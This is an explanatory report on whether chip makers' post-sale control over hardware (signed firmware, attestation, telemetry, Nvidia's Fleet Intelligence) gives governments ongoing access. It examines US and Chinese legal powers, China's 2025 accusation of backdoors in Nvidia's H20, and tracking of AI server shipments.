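# Does remote control over sold chips and computing hardware give foreign governments ongoing access?

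## What control over sold hardware means, and when it amounts to foreign access

Remote control over sold hardware is the influence a maker keeps over a device after selling it. A modern phone, car, router or server runs software that its maker wrote and keeps fixing for years. Many devices also send operating data back to the maker, and some work poorly or not at all without the maker's online service. Most buyers want this arrangement because a device soon becomes insecure if nobody can fix its software. It becomes a concern for governments when the buyer and maker are in different countries, because the maker answers to its own government and the buyer has no say in what that government asks the maker to do.

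Ongoing access means a continuing ability, after the sale, to observe a device, change it, disable it or read its data from outside. In public debate, people often use two narrower terms in its place, "backdoor" and "kill switch". A backdoor is a way into a device that the owner has not been told about or cannot refuse. A kill switch is a function that lets someone other than the owner disable a device remotely. A maker can have ongoing access without either, through ordinary updates that the manual describes and the customer welcomes, so a truthful denial that a product contains a backdoor does not rule out ongoing access.

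### One server, four kinds of access

Suppose a university in Brazil buys a server containing an H100, a graphics processor (GPU) that the American company Nvidia makes for AI work in data centres. Several small processors inside the chip start it and control what runs on it. The host computer runs Nvidia's driver, the program through which the operating system uses the chip. The main board also carries a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets an administrator restart the machine or reinstall its software over a network, even while the rest of the server is off. The controller has its own firmware (the low-level software that starts and controls a chip), usually from the company that built the server, so the university depends on at least two vendors.

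Observing the server is the mildest kind of access. It works mainly through telemetry, the operating data that a device sends to a remote service, such as temperature, power draw, error counts and software versions. Power draw shows when a large job is running, and the device's network address gives its rough location. This telemetry usually comes from software that the owner can decline to install, such as Nvidia's monitoring service for data centres.

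Attestation, in which a chip signs a statement proving its identity and the state of its firmware, can also reveal information to an outsider. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) traces how it works on Nvidia's H100. Nvidia burns a unique secret key into each chip during manufacture. When the chip starts, it derives a second key from this secret and measurements of its firmware (cryptographic hashes, which change if the firmware changes). It uses the second key to sign a report of 64 measurement records. A program on the customer's side first checks with an Nvidia service whether the company has revoked any of the chip's certificates, then downloads the expected measurements from another Nvidia service and compares them with the report. The procedure protects the customer against a counterfeit or tampered chip, but it also sends queries about an individual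 chip to Nvidia's servers, from which the company could in principle learn that the chip is in use.

Changing the server is a stronger power, and it depends on signed firmware. The maker signs each version with a secret key, and the device refuses any version without a valid signature. The root of trust, a set of keys and code fixed in a chip, does the first check, and all the chip's later security checks depend on it. On the H100, as Gu and colleagues reconstruct it, fixed code checks the firmware of a security processor. On boards that have a separate controller chip, that chip checks the firmware as well. The driver then passes the security processor the firmware for a second processor, which manages the whole chip, and the security processor verifies Nvidia's signature before the new code may run. This firmware typically comes bundled with the driver, so a technician in Brazil who installs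 a new driver to fix a bug also puts new Nvidia code into the chip, which the university can't write or change. The technician still has to install it, because nothing in this chain lets Nvidia push an update into a server whose owner has not set it to accept updates automatically.

Sold hardware can be disabled remotely in several ways. Anyone who controls the management controller can switch the server off. A vendor could sign an update that stops the chip under certain conditions, or shut down an online service the product depends on. It could also revoke the chip's certificates, so that the chip would still calculate but customers who insist on attestation would no longer trust it. Some researchers want the ability to disable chips built in deliberately. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, suggest that reliable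 location reports could show where exported chips have ended up and allow those in countries under export controls to be deactivated, so that companies could keep selling to third countries. Other proposals would let a chip run at full capacity only while it holds a valid signed permit. O'Gara and colleagues also warn that governments could use carelessly designed versions of such mechanisms for surveillance.

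Reading the data on the server, such as a medical dataset or a model's weights, is the hardest of the four. An outsider needs to run code where the data is unencrypted and then have a way to send it out. Whoever controls the chip's firmware can always meet the first condition, because the chip has to hold data unencrypted while it works on it.

Nvidia sells a protection called confidential computing, but it is not designed to protect customers from Nvidia itself. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the version on Nvidia's later Blackwell chips. Memory on the host stays encrypted under keys that the host's operating system never holds, the links between processor and chip carry only encrypted traffic, and the chip releases its session keys only after attestation succeeds. This is a real defence against a data centre's operator or an intruder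 who has taken over the host. Gu and colleagues assume an adversary who controls the host machine. They do not count Nvidia as an adversary, and could hardly do so, since its signed firmware runs inside the protected area. The guarantee also does not cover availability, so whoever controls the host can still stop the work.

Most forms of remote control and access need a network connection. The connection carries telemetry and stolen data out of the building and lets an intruder reach the management controller. But a technician can install an update from a disk, and a chip can be designed to stop working on a set date, or when a permit expires, without receiving any signal.

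### The power of the signing key

A careful inspector may find a backdoor in a device, but a vendor's power to sign new firmware leaves nothing comparable to find. The device contains only the public key, which it uses to check signatures, while the vendor keeps the private key. Even if all of the current firmware is harmless, whoever holds the private key can later replace it with different firmware, and the device will accept the replacement as genuine. A thief who stole the key would have the same power, as would a government that could give the vendor orders.

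A malicious update carries a signature that only the vendor's key can produce, so its discovery would implicate the vendor and might ruin it. This risk makes signed updates poorly suited to spying on many customers for years. It is less of a deterrent to a single use on a few selected machines, or to use in a war, when the vendor's reputation may no longer be its government's main concern.

The owner has some defences, but all have drawbacks. The university can refuse updates so that it knows its firmware will not change, but it then keeps every flaw that the updates would have fixed. Researchers have published many vulnerabilities in the confidential-computing features of Intel and AMD processors, on which Nvidia's version depends, and Gu and colleagues note that these need timely firmware fixes. New AI software will also eventually need a newer driver. Refusing updates gives no protection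 against code that is already in the chip.

Cutting the server off is more thorough. If the university blocks outgoing traffic and isolates the management controller, it closes the channels for telemetry and remote commands, but it also loses remote support and the online part of attestation. A server that has to answer users on the internet cannot be fully isolated, though its management port can. A milder option is to keep the network connection but exclude the vendor, which requires staff who can do the vendor's job. According to an analyst cited in The Christian Science Monitor's *US likely exaggerated Huawei threat, security experts say*, Britain did this with the Chinese equipment maker Huawei, which could not directly maintain mobile base stations and had to leave the work to local operators.

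Inspection is slow and seldom conclusive. Gu and colleagues, of IBM Research and Ohio State University, could not read most of the code they studied because Nvidia keeps it closed. They inferred what the chip's processors do by intercepting traffic between them and the driver and comparing the results with Nvidia's patents. In one test, they read all of a 16-megabyte window onto the chip's control registers, which took about four million reads. With confidential computing on, all but 1,042 reads returned zero, and public documents do not explain what all of the remaining values are for. The team asked Nvidia to account for them. Nothing in the test suggests a backdoor, but it shows that even a capable outside laboratory can learn only so much without the maker's help.

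Inspecting a vendor's code does not settle the argument either, because an exploitable mistake and a deliberate weakness can look the same in code. An inspector needs other evidence to establish intent. The Internet Governance Project's *Let’s have an honest conversation about Huawei* (2019) points out that a British review centre found "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's engineering, but the country's cyber security agency did not attribute them to Chinese state interference.

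### How a government reaches the vendor

A government that holds no keys may still be able to give orders to the company that does. The United States has several legal ways to do this, which cover different things.

Export licensing applies before the sale. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, can attach conditions to a licence, such as reports on where the goods go, and an exporter that breaks them violates the export rules. BIS could use such a condition to make a vendor keep a channel to its chips that it would not otherwise keep. This power covers only sales that need a licence, and a company can avoid a condition by giving up the sale. It does not authorise BIS to read a customer's data. Export controls can, however, work as a slow way to disable sold hardware, because they also cover software that is not freely published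 and so can keep a blacklisted customer from receiving some updates and support.

The CLOUD Act of 2018 obliges providers of communication services and remote computing services to hand over data already in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever they store it. Swire and Daskal, writing for readers outside the United States, stress the Act's limits. It serves only criminal investigations and gives no power to intelligence agencies. Prosecutors need a warrant from a judge who finds probable cause to obtain the content of communications, but a court order on a lower standard is enough for most other records about communications. The provider can challenge the demand and can tell its customer about it unless a court forbids this. The Act does not reach a European company that does business only in Europe, because American courts have no jurisdiction over it.

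Sources disagree about whether the Act expanded American power. In a case about Microsoft's servers in Ireland, a federal appeals court had ruled that such warrants did not apply beyond the US border, while several other courts disagreed. The Supreme Court was about to decide when Congress changed the law, according to *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act*, a report by Congress's own research staff, the Congressional Research Service. The US Department of Justice maintains that the Act restored settled practice and gave investigators no new authority to acquire data. Swire and Daskal think the government would probably have won in the Supreme Court.

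For the university in Brazil, the more pressing question is whether a vendor "controls" data that it could fetch by sending out an update. Nvidia plainly possesses the telemetry on its own servers, but not the research data on the university's server. Swire and Daskal describe the case law on control as highly dependent on the facts, so the question is open to argument. It would still be a stretch to use a statute about disclosing data to order a vendor to rewrite firmware, and nothing in the statute provides for switching a device off.

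Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) is the intelligence counterpart. It lets the government collect the communications of foreigners outside the United States without a separate court order for each target. A special court approves the procedures for up to a year at a time, and the government then directs "electronic communication service providers" to assist. A chip maker does not obviously qualify as one, but a vendor that services or manages a customer's machines comes closer since Congress widened the definition in 2024 to include service providers with access to equipment that carries or stores communications.

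How much help the government may demand is also contested. A Senate bill summarised by Congress Docket would require any technical assistance to be necessary and narrowly tailored, and providers would not have to comply until the court had approved the method. A House bill, whose text the U.S. Congress has published, would add court supervision of such demands and repeal the wider definition. The bills' sponsors evidently think the existing limits are too loose. Even on a broad reading, Section 702 allows the government to acquire communications but does not authorise it to disable anything.

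Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that directives already in force stay binding until they expire, and that the court can still hold a provider in contempt for disobeying one. Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026) reports that collection can continue until 17 March 2027. As of 18 November, Congress had not decided whether to restore the power through the annual defence bill, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). If it does not, the government will generally need an individual order for each target, with probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent, which an ordinary university would seldom be.

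China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 is much less detailed. Article 7 obliges all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with intelligence work. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies request that help, and Article 16 lets their officers enter restricted premises and read or collect files, according to the Government of Canada's *China’s intelligence law and the country’s future intelligence competitions*. Carlsson (2025), in *Kinas underrättelselag*, a Swedish analysis of the law, observes that a draft listed the kinds of body it would cover, but the final text replaced the list with "organisations", apparently to avoid leaving any out. Carlsson interprets the duty as covering the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese groups and the Chinese branches of foreign companies, but not those branches' parent companies abroad. The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center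 (2023) also warned that China's security laws may compel Chinese nationals who work for American firms in China to assist its intelligence services.

Huawei has long argued that no Chinese statute empowers the authorities to make a company put a backdoor into equipment it sells abroad. It relied on a 2018 opinion from the Beijing law firm Zhong Lun. Clifford Chance, a London firm, reviewed the opinion and called it "a sound analysis", but noted that the firm was not authorised to advise on Chinese law. In the Financial Times' *Is Huawei compelled by Chinese law to help with espionage?*, other lawyers rejected the conclusion and pointed out that nobody had ever tested the law on this point. Hoffman and Kania (2018), in *Huawei and the ambiguity of China's intelligence and counter-espionage laws*, compare Huawei's assurances with Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law. The article requires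 help only "in accordance with the law", which a defender of Huawei can cite, but this is weak support when the law's other duties are, as Tanner (2017) put it in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, "ill-defined and open-ended".

Carlsson's answer makes the dispute over the law's wording seem secondary. Chinese companies find it hard to refuse the security services because the courts belong to the same party-state. This was already true before 2017, and the law confirmed existing practice. This view is more persuasive, and it identifies the main difference from the United States, where a company can challenge the government in court and sometimes win. The difference is one of degree, because an American vendor that depends on Washington for export licences and contracts also has reasons to cooperate that aren't written in any law.

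### Four questions for each case

Whether control over sold hardware amounts to foreign access depends on the device, vendor and government. The same four questions apply to each of the following cases.

1. Is there a channel? It may be an update mechanism, a telemetry service, a management port or an online service that the device needs.
2. What does the channel allow: observing, changing, disabling or reading data? A location report and a firmware update are both channels, and the second permits far more.
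3. Who can command it? The vendor usually can. Its government may be able to as well, by statute, by licence, by ownership or by pressure.
4. Has anyone used it against the owner's wishes?

The last question is the hardest to answer from public evidence. People notice when a device stops working, but copying data leaves the original in place and can go unnoticed. A lack of known spying is therefore weaker evidence of restraint than a lack of known shutdowns.

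## China's accusation against Nvidia's H20 chip

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in the H20, an AI chip designed for Chinese customers. The regulator published no test results with its accusation, so anyone judging the case has to rely on the wording of the accusation and of Nvidia's denial, and on what outsiders know about how such chips work.

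### A chip designed around export rules

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. After Washington tightened the rules in 2023, Nvidia developed the H20 for the Chinese market and kept its performance low enough to stay within the limits, according to DW's *网信办约谈后 英伟达：芯片没有“后门”漏洞*. Nvidia's sales in China were $17 billion in the financial year to January 2025, or 13% of its total sales, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025).

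The Trump administration blocked H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. The summons came about two weeks later, when Nvidia expected to sell hundreds of thousands more of the chips (Tang, 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*).

Many in China had not welcomed the chip's return. According to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), scepticism grew after two members of Trump's cabinet, Scott Bessent and Howard Lutnick, publicly played down the H20 as a "fourth-generation" chip and said its sale could slow the growth of Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival. On 21 July China's Ministry of State Security warned the public that foreign manufacturers might have built backdoors into some chips and could use them to control devices remotely. It suggested that people in sensitive posts use domestic chips and operating systems.

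### What the regulator alleged

The CAC gave two reasons for the summons. Some American lawmakers had called for "tracking and positioning" functions in exported chips, and "U.S. artificial intelligence experts" had disclosed that Nvidia's tracking and "remote shutdown" technologies "have matured", in the English wording of Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025). The CAC did not name the experts or say where they had disclosed this.

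Read literally, the claim about the experts is that Nvidia knows how to build the technology, which doesn't mean its products contain it. Some English-language coverage missed this distinction. In *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, the security expert Schneier (2025) quotes a news report that said the experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips "have location tracking". The regulator had encouraged this reading by ordering Nvidia, in the same statement, to explain the backdoor risks of H20s already sold in China.

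The experts' claim probably goes back to Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who has designed chips. *How the United States Installs 'Backdoors' in Chips* (2025), by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state television, supports this inference by crediting Foster with the judgement that the technology is mature. In May 2025 Foster had told Reuters that the means to track chips were readily available and that much of the technology was already in Nvidia's products. Independent technical experts interviewed by Reuters agreed. Foster also wanted to stop chips without a valid export licence from starting, but Reuters described this as technically harder, and he still wanted to ask chip makers how they would do it. If Foster was the source, the regulator had reasonable support for its claim about tracking but almost none for its claim about remote shutdown.

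The regulator therefore seems to have treated proposals for future chips as features of an existing one. The US Chip Security Act, which Foster helped to introduce in May 2025, would require location checks, but Congress had not passed it when the CAC acted. The mistake is understandable, because American advocates of chip controls had often stressed how little new hardware their schemes would need. A White House plan published a week before the summons recommended exploring "new and existing location verification features". Yuyuan Tantian also cited a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, which found that leading companies' chips already had many of the functions required for such controls. These include the secret key and the signed attestation described in the previous section. A location check could use both, but it would also need a server to time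 the chip's replies and software on the customer's machine to pass them on. The regulator offered no evidence that anyone had built such a system for the H20.

The summons was legally a mild step. Geopolitechs explains that Chinese law does not usually treat a summons as a penalty, and that fines under the laws the CAC cited are capped at 500,000 yuan for a company, a trivial sum for Nvidia. A formal cybersecurity review, which the CAC did not open with the summons, is far more serious. The CAC opened one into the American memory-chip maker Micron on 31 March 2023 and failed the company on 21 May. Some operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove Micron's products, and many other Chinese firms became wary of buying them. Chinese buyers knew about the Micron case when the CAC summoned Nvidia.

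### What Nvidia denied

Nvidia answered the same day that its chips have no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them". On 5 August it published a longer statement by David Reber, its chief security officer, titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. Each of these three denials is narrower than it first appears.

Reber writes that Nvidia's chips do not have backdoors and should not, because any secret way in is a vulnerability that criminals could also find. The main example is the Clipper chip of 1993, an encryption chip promoted by the US National Security Agency (NSA), which let the government recover the keys to users' conversations. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and the project failed. The example supports Reber's argument that built-in access is bad engineering, but it is less useful to a buyer worried about the H20, because the US government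 promoted Clipper openly, while China fears hidden access.

The scope of Nvidia's denial of kill switches depends on how it describes them. Reber objects to built-in controls that could disable a chip remotely "without user knowledge and consent", and compares them to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. This rules out a secret shutdown circuit, but not a shutdown function that arrives in an update the customer has agreed to install or one the customer has accepted in a contract.

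On spyware, Nvidia accepts that its software runs diagnostics, monitors performance, reports bugs and installs patches, but says it does all this with the user's knowledge and consent. Reber distinguishes optional software under the user's control from functions fixed in hardware. The distinction is fair, and it matters because an owner who objects to optional software can remove it, which isn't possible with a function built into the chip.

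Reber's denial does not mention signed firmware. Even if every sentence in it is true, Nvidia could still change what an H20 does the next time its owner updates the firmware. The closest Reber gets to mentioning this ability is a reference to "timely patching."

Reber also could not promise what Nvidia would do under orders from Washington. The statement ends by promising that Nvidia's chips will never have backdoors, but a company cannot bind Congress. Much of the statement argues against American proposals for mandatory controls, so it was partly addressed to Congress. By 3 December 2026 the company's tone in Washington had changed. Its chief executive told a Senate committee that Nvidia had deployed monitoring software called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling, that it was committed to sharing information with the US government, and that its responsibility was to comply fully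 with government policy (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). This does not contradict the denial of spyware, because customers choose whether to install the software, but it shows that a company can truthfully deny spying on its customers while offering to help its own government find its chips.

### What evidence there was

Chinese state media continued to press Nvidia in August. The Standard's *Chinese state media says Nvidia H20 chips not safe for China* reported that the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, demanded "convincing security proofs" from the company. The closest thing to evidence on the Chinese side is a set of technical explanations published by other outlets, which describe how someone could build a backdoor into an H20 but don't report finding one.

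Yuyuan Tantian proposed several designs. A hidden circuit in the chip's power management could cut the power or push the voltage into an unstable range once a preset condition was met, such as 500 hours of use. The firmware that starts the chip could check the chip's location or authorisation and halt startup if the check failed. An update to CUDA, the Nvidia software on which most AI programs run, could deliver an instruction that activates a dormant function.

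Some of these ideas are easier to test than others. Chinese companies had built AI systems around the H20 before Washington blocked it in April 2025, so a 500-hour timer, which would run out after about three weeks of continuous use, would already have shut down many machines. An active start-up check that rejected Chinese locations would have been noticed even sooner. A function that waits for a particular date or signal is much harder to rule out, because the chip would work normally until then. The update route does exist, but it gives Nvidia the same power over customers in every country.

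Chinese specialists made a better argument about verification. In *警惕!芯片安装“后门”,招数不少*, an article in the state-run Global Times, Ma and Wu (2025) quote Liu Xinran of the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications. Liu pointed out that most details of the H20's design are secret and its drivers and firmware are closed, so nobody outside Nvidia could check the company's denial quickly. The IBM and Ohio State team that studied the related H100 ran into the same obstacle. But the argument also applies to the accusation, because a regulator with no more access than other outsiders cannot know that the chip has a backdoor.

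Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, suggested to the Global Times that American intelligence agencies might plant code without the manufacturer's help. He cited an agency that had broken into an American hard-disk company and altered the firmware of new drives. If so, Nvidia's denial could be sincere but wrong. But an agency would need Nvidia's signing key, a flaw in the chip's signature check, or a way to tamper with the chip before it was sold.

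The Global Times also reported an example that works against its case. In 2017, researchers at a Russian security company discovered that setting a hidden bit would disable Intel's Management Engine, a small separate processor in Intel's chipsets. The Chinese firm Qianxin counted this as a backdoor switch that the NSA might have asked for, but the bit turns off a component that many security specialists distrust. If the NSA did ask for it, the simplest explanation is that it wanted to close a possible channel into US government computers.

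Specialists outside China mostly noted how little the CAC had disclosed. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, was "skeptical" of a deliberate backdoor because the announcement lacked detail, according to a news report that a reader quoted beneath Schneier's post. Schneier relayed the accusation without judging it. Other readers objected that a graphics processor does not handle the network itself, so a remote command could not reach it in a data centre that blocks outside connections. Comments from the public carry little authority, but this point is correct for any function that needs a signal.

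Proving the accusation would require evidence from a particular chip or firmware version. A laboratory could grind H20s down layer by layer and photograph a circuit with no legitimate function. It could also extract firmware that contains a shutdown routine and show what triggers it, or record an H20 server sending out its location when the owner had installed nothing that should do so. A second laboratory would need to repeat the result, and investigators would still need evidence of intent.

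Nvidia would find it almost impossible to refute the charge completely. It could open its source code to Chinese inspectors, let them confirm that it produces the firmware on the chips, and explain any register whose purpose is unclear. This would make a hidden function in the inspected version much less likely, but it would not cover the next version Nvidia signs. The People's Daily was therefore demanding a proof that no maker of updatable chips, Chinese or foreign, could fully supply.

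### Trackers in the shipments

Two weeks after the summons, Reuters reported in *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* that US authorities had secretly put location trackers in shipments of AI servers that they thought smugglers might divert to China. The report partly confirmed Chinese suspicions of American tracking, though not about the H20. Its main sources, two people with direct knowledge of the tactic, said it applied only to selected shipments under investigation. Five other people in the server trade said they knew of trackers in shipments from manufacturers such as Dell and Super Micro, containing chips from Nvidia and AMD.

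Investigators usually hid the trackers in the packaging. In one 2024 case, a shipment of Dell servers had large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones inside the packaging and the servers. One source said the large trackers were roughly the size of a smartphone. BIS typically takes part in the tracking, sometimes with the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations. Agents may have a judge's warrant or only internal administrative approval, and they do not always tell the manufacturer. The method dates back at least to 1985, when US customs officers intercepted a crate from Hughes Aircraft at a Houston airport and fitted it with a tracker.

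Dell said it was not aware of any such government initiative. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* quotes Nvidia's reply, as reported by another outlet: "We don't install secret tracking devices in our products." That reply is compatible with the agency's account, in which the government is responsible for the trackers.

In *H20 Hate From Official China*, published in the newsletter ChinaTalk, Schneider and Zhang concluded that China's security services had been "onto something". But they also wrote that officials had put the trackers into chips, which the news agency had not reported. A tracker in a shipment is a separate object with its own transmitter and power supply. It transmits its location but cannot read data, change firmware or stop a chip. Anyone who finds it can remove it, and smugglers know to look for one. Two resellers in China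 told Reuters that they regularly search diverted servers for trackers, and US prosecutors have quoted a message telling a defendant to look carefully for a tracker on servers containing Nvidia's H200 chips.

A tracking function in the chip itself would be present in every unit sold, including those bought by law-abiding customers. The owner could not remove it, so it would last as long as the chip, and whoever held the signing key might be able to expand what it could do. The trackers also targeted suspected smuggling, whereas Nvidia was selling the H20 to China with Washington's permission. Still, they show that the American government was willing to secretly monitor AI hardware after its sale and could do so without the vendor's cooperation.

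### From the H20 to the H200

In the weeks around the summons, Chinese officials sent notices to a range of companies discouraging use of the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025), but they did not ban the chip outright. The advice was strongest for government and national security work, where a government that really feared foreign access would act first.

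On 8 December 2025 the United States agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. It gave formal approval in January 2026, but capped the volume and required an outside laboratory to check the chips' capabilities. Wang and Delach, who trace these steps in *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, report that Beijing authorised 400,000 H200s for Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but that the companies did not immediately place orders.

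The first H200 deliveries came in August 2026 under case-by-case Chinese import licences. American licences were understood to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but most of the chips had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). By early November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters (published by AsiaOne as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026). Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. An eight-chip H200 server cost more than six million yuan on the mainland's unofficial market at the end of October, about three times its price a year earlier, so weak demand did not explain the backlog.

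Beijing has rationed Nvidia's chips. If it believed they contained a kill switch, it would have reason to keep all of them away from important work, whatever Chinese manufacturers could offer instead. In July officials told companies that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training AI models, but wanted them to give priority to Chinese processors for inference, the everyday running of finished models. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have also ordered more than three million of a weaker Nvidia product, the RTX Pro 5500, for over $35 billion. Those cards depend on Nvidia's software too. Keeping H200s in Hong Kong gives little protection against a backdoor, since Nvidia's signature works there as well.

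Rationing fits support for domestic chipmakers better than it fits security concerns. Chinese alternatives cannot yet match the H200, which is especially useful for training, so Beijing lets in some chips for that purpose and reserves as much of the remaining demand as it can for its own industry. Wang and Delach found writers in Chinese official media and related commentary worrying that Nvidia's presence would deprive local companies of customers and experience. They also put Beijing's subsidies for its chip industry at as much as $70 billion. Security could also explain the preference for domestic chips in inference, because a remote shutdown would do more damage to a service with millions of users than to a training run that engineers can restart. But inference is also the work that weaker domestic chips can do most easily.

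The commentary puts even more emphasis on dependence, which overlaps with both motives. When Washington halted H20 sales in April 2025, companies that had planned around the chip lost their supply, although the chips they already owned were unaffected. Reliance on CUDA deepens the problem because switching to another maker's chips means rewriting software. A buyer can reasonably fear this kind of control without believing in any backdoor. Reuters gives dependence as the reason for the stockpile in Hong Kong.

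The accusation was useful to several parts of the Chinese state. Schneider and Zhang suggest that the security services, which already distrust foreign technology, wanted Nvidia to lobby against tracking laws in Washington, and Reber's statement did argue against such laws. Industrial officials could use the accusation to steer buyers towards Huawei and perhaps push Nvidia's prices down. Diplomats could claim that China had not asked for the H20's return and so owed nothing for it. These motives are informed guesswork, but they would explain why the charge could spread through official media without any published finding to support it.

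Even some buyers with the most to fear from American access have been willing to use the chips. Procurement records show that a Chinese university with close ties to military research acquired H200s, according to Leong (2026) in *NVIDIA H200 AI Chips Slipped Past US Bans Into Chinese Military University*. Wang and Delach had judged the backdoor allegations enough to deter military modellers from using Nvidia's chips. A military laboratory can keep its machines off outside networks and may have decided the remaining risk was worth taking.

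## What Nvidia's monitoring service reports from customers' data centres

In December 2025, four months after China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia about hidden tracking, the company confirmed that it had built software that could show which country its chips were operating in. Reuters broke the story, which The Star ran as *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025). Nvidia announced the software as a maintenance tool for data centres. It first offered the service to selected customers as GPU Health, then released it generally as Fleet Intelligence on 11 May 2026 (Pinkston, 2026, *NVIDIA Launches Fleet Intelligence for GPU Monitoring*).

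Both descriptions are accurate. A company that runs thousands of GPUs wants to know which ones are overheating, failing or idle, and Nvidia can use the same records to see where its chips are. Fleet Intelligence is free. It is the best-documented example of what an AI chip vendor can see after a sale, because Nvidia has published the code that runs on customers' servers and detailed documentation of the records it keeps.

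### From the server to Nvidia's cloud

Nvidia's monitoring service starts only after the customer sets it up. An administrator installs an agent, a small program that runs in the background on each server. The administrator then creates a token on Nvidia's website and runs a command that exchanges it for a login credential, as Nvidia's *Usage* explains. From then on, the agent sends its readings over an encrypted connection to Nvidia's cloud platform. The server appears on the customer's dashboard within about five minutes.

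According to Nvidia (2026), the agent reads each GPU's power draw, temperature, clock speed, workload, memory use and errors. It also reads the activity of the server's processor, disks and network, and the versions of its drivers and other software. Nvidia's *Get inventory report*, a reference page for programmers, shows that each server's record also includes hardware serial numbers, the server's name, its public and private network addresses and the date it joined the service.

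The list does not include the customer's files or model weights. But anyone with the load figures for a whole fleet could see how many chips were busy at once and for how long, and so estimate the size of a training run. A rival company or an intelligence agency would find that useful even without knowing what the model was for.

Nvidia keeps the data for 365 days unless the customer chooses another period, according to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*. A server that leaves the service and rejoins keeps its original joining date in the inventory, and a server that the customer has removed still appears in inventory reports with the date of removal.

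Nvidia analyses the data for its own purposes as well as storing it for customers. It collects what it calls "anonymous signals" about faults across all installations so that it can learn to predict failures, which is an ordinary use of telemetry.

The agent is no longer the only source of data. The release notes in Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* mention an "out-of-band" collector, which works outside the server's operating system. The service now also records names for baseboard management controllers, so the collector probably gets its data from them. To know everything the service receives, an owner would have to examine both the collector and the agent.

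### The daily integrity check

Temperature and power readings pass through software that the customer controls, so a customer could falsify them. Attestation gives Nvidia stronger evidence about the chip itself because the chip signs the result with a key that never leaves it.

The check runs once a day, or whenever the customer asks. The agent gets a nonce, a random number used only once, from Nvidia's servers. The chip measures its firmware and signs the measurements together with the nonce, which prevents anyone from passing off an old report as a new one. The agent sends the signed evidence to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service, which compares the measurements with the values Nvidia recorded when it built the firmware and returns a pass or a fail to Fleet Intelligence.

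Nvidia therefore learns each day that a particular chip is switched on and connected.

Only Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin chips support this check. Chips from the older Hopper generation can join the service and send telemetry without it, as can the still older Ampere chips, which Nvidia added later. The H100, a Hopper chip, can sign attestation reports, but Fleet Intelligence does not use them. An Nvidia official told Reuters that Blackwell has more security features for attestation than its predecessors and that the company was looking at options for the older chips. Nvidia's *RPM Installation* also restricts the check to servers with confidential computing switched off.

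These limits matter for the dispute with China because the H20 and H200, the chips that Washington has allowed Nvidia to sell there, are Hopper chips. Even if every Chinese buyer installed the agent, Nvidia would receive telemetry from those chips with no chip signature to support it.

### What the service reveals about location

Each server's record has fields for its country, region, city, latitude and longitude. The reference page does not explain how the service gets this information, but there are three possible sources.

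The service also records the server's public internet address. Commercial databases match such addresses to places, usually well enough to identify the country. The agent's published code, documented in Nvidia's *machineinfo* (2026), already uses the address to look up the company that hosts the server.

The Nvidia official told Reuters that the software would also use the delay in communication with Nvidia's servers to estimate a chip's location, about as precisely as other internet services can.

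The customer can also supply a location. Customers sort their servers into "compute zones", each representing a region or a data centre, and Nvidia's *Grouping and Tagging* explains that they can edit a zone's GPS coordinates. A location taken from the zone is therefore only the customer's statement.

The records can look more precise than they are. A sample record on the reference page gives a Baltimore server's coordinates to four decimal places, which is precise enough to identify a single building. Neither an internet address nor a time delay can normally locate a server that closely.

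The service would not be hard to deceive. *Privacy Preserving Verifiable Geofencing with Residency Proofs for Sovereign Workloads* (Krishnan, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a technical proposal by engineers from companies including Intel and Oracle, warns that VPNs and proxies easily defeat location checks based on internet addresses. A smuggler in Shenzhen could send the agent's traffic through a rented server in Malaysia, and Nvidia would see a Malaysian address. Checks based on reply times are harder to cheat, because a detour can only make a reply arrive later.

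Attestation does not solve this problem, because the signed evidence does not include the chip's location. Nvidia's *attestation* (2026) lists the contents as a certificate, the nonce, the measurements and some version numbers. The smuggled chip could pass its daily check through the Malaysian server, since its identity and firmware would be genuine.

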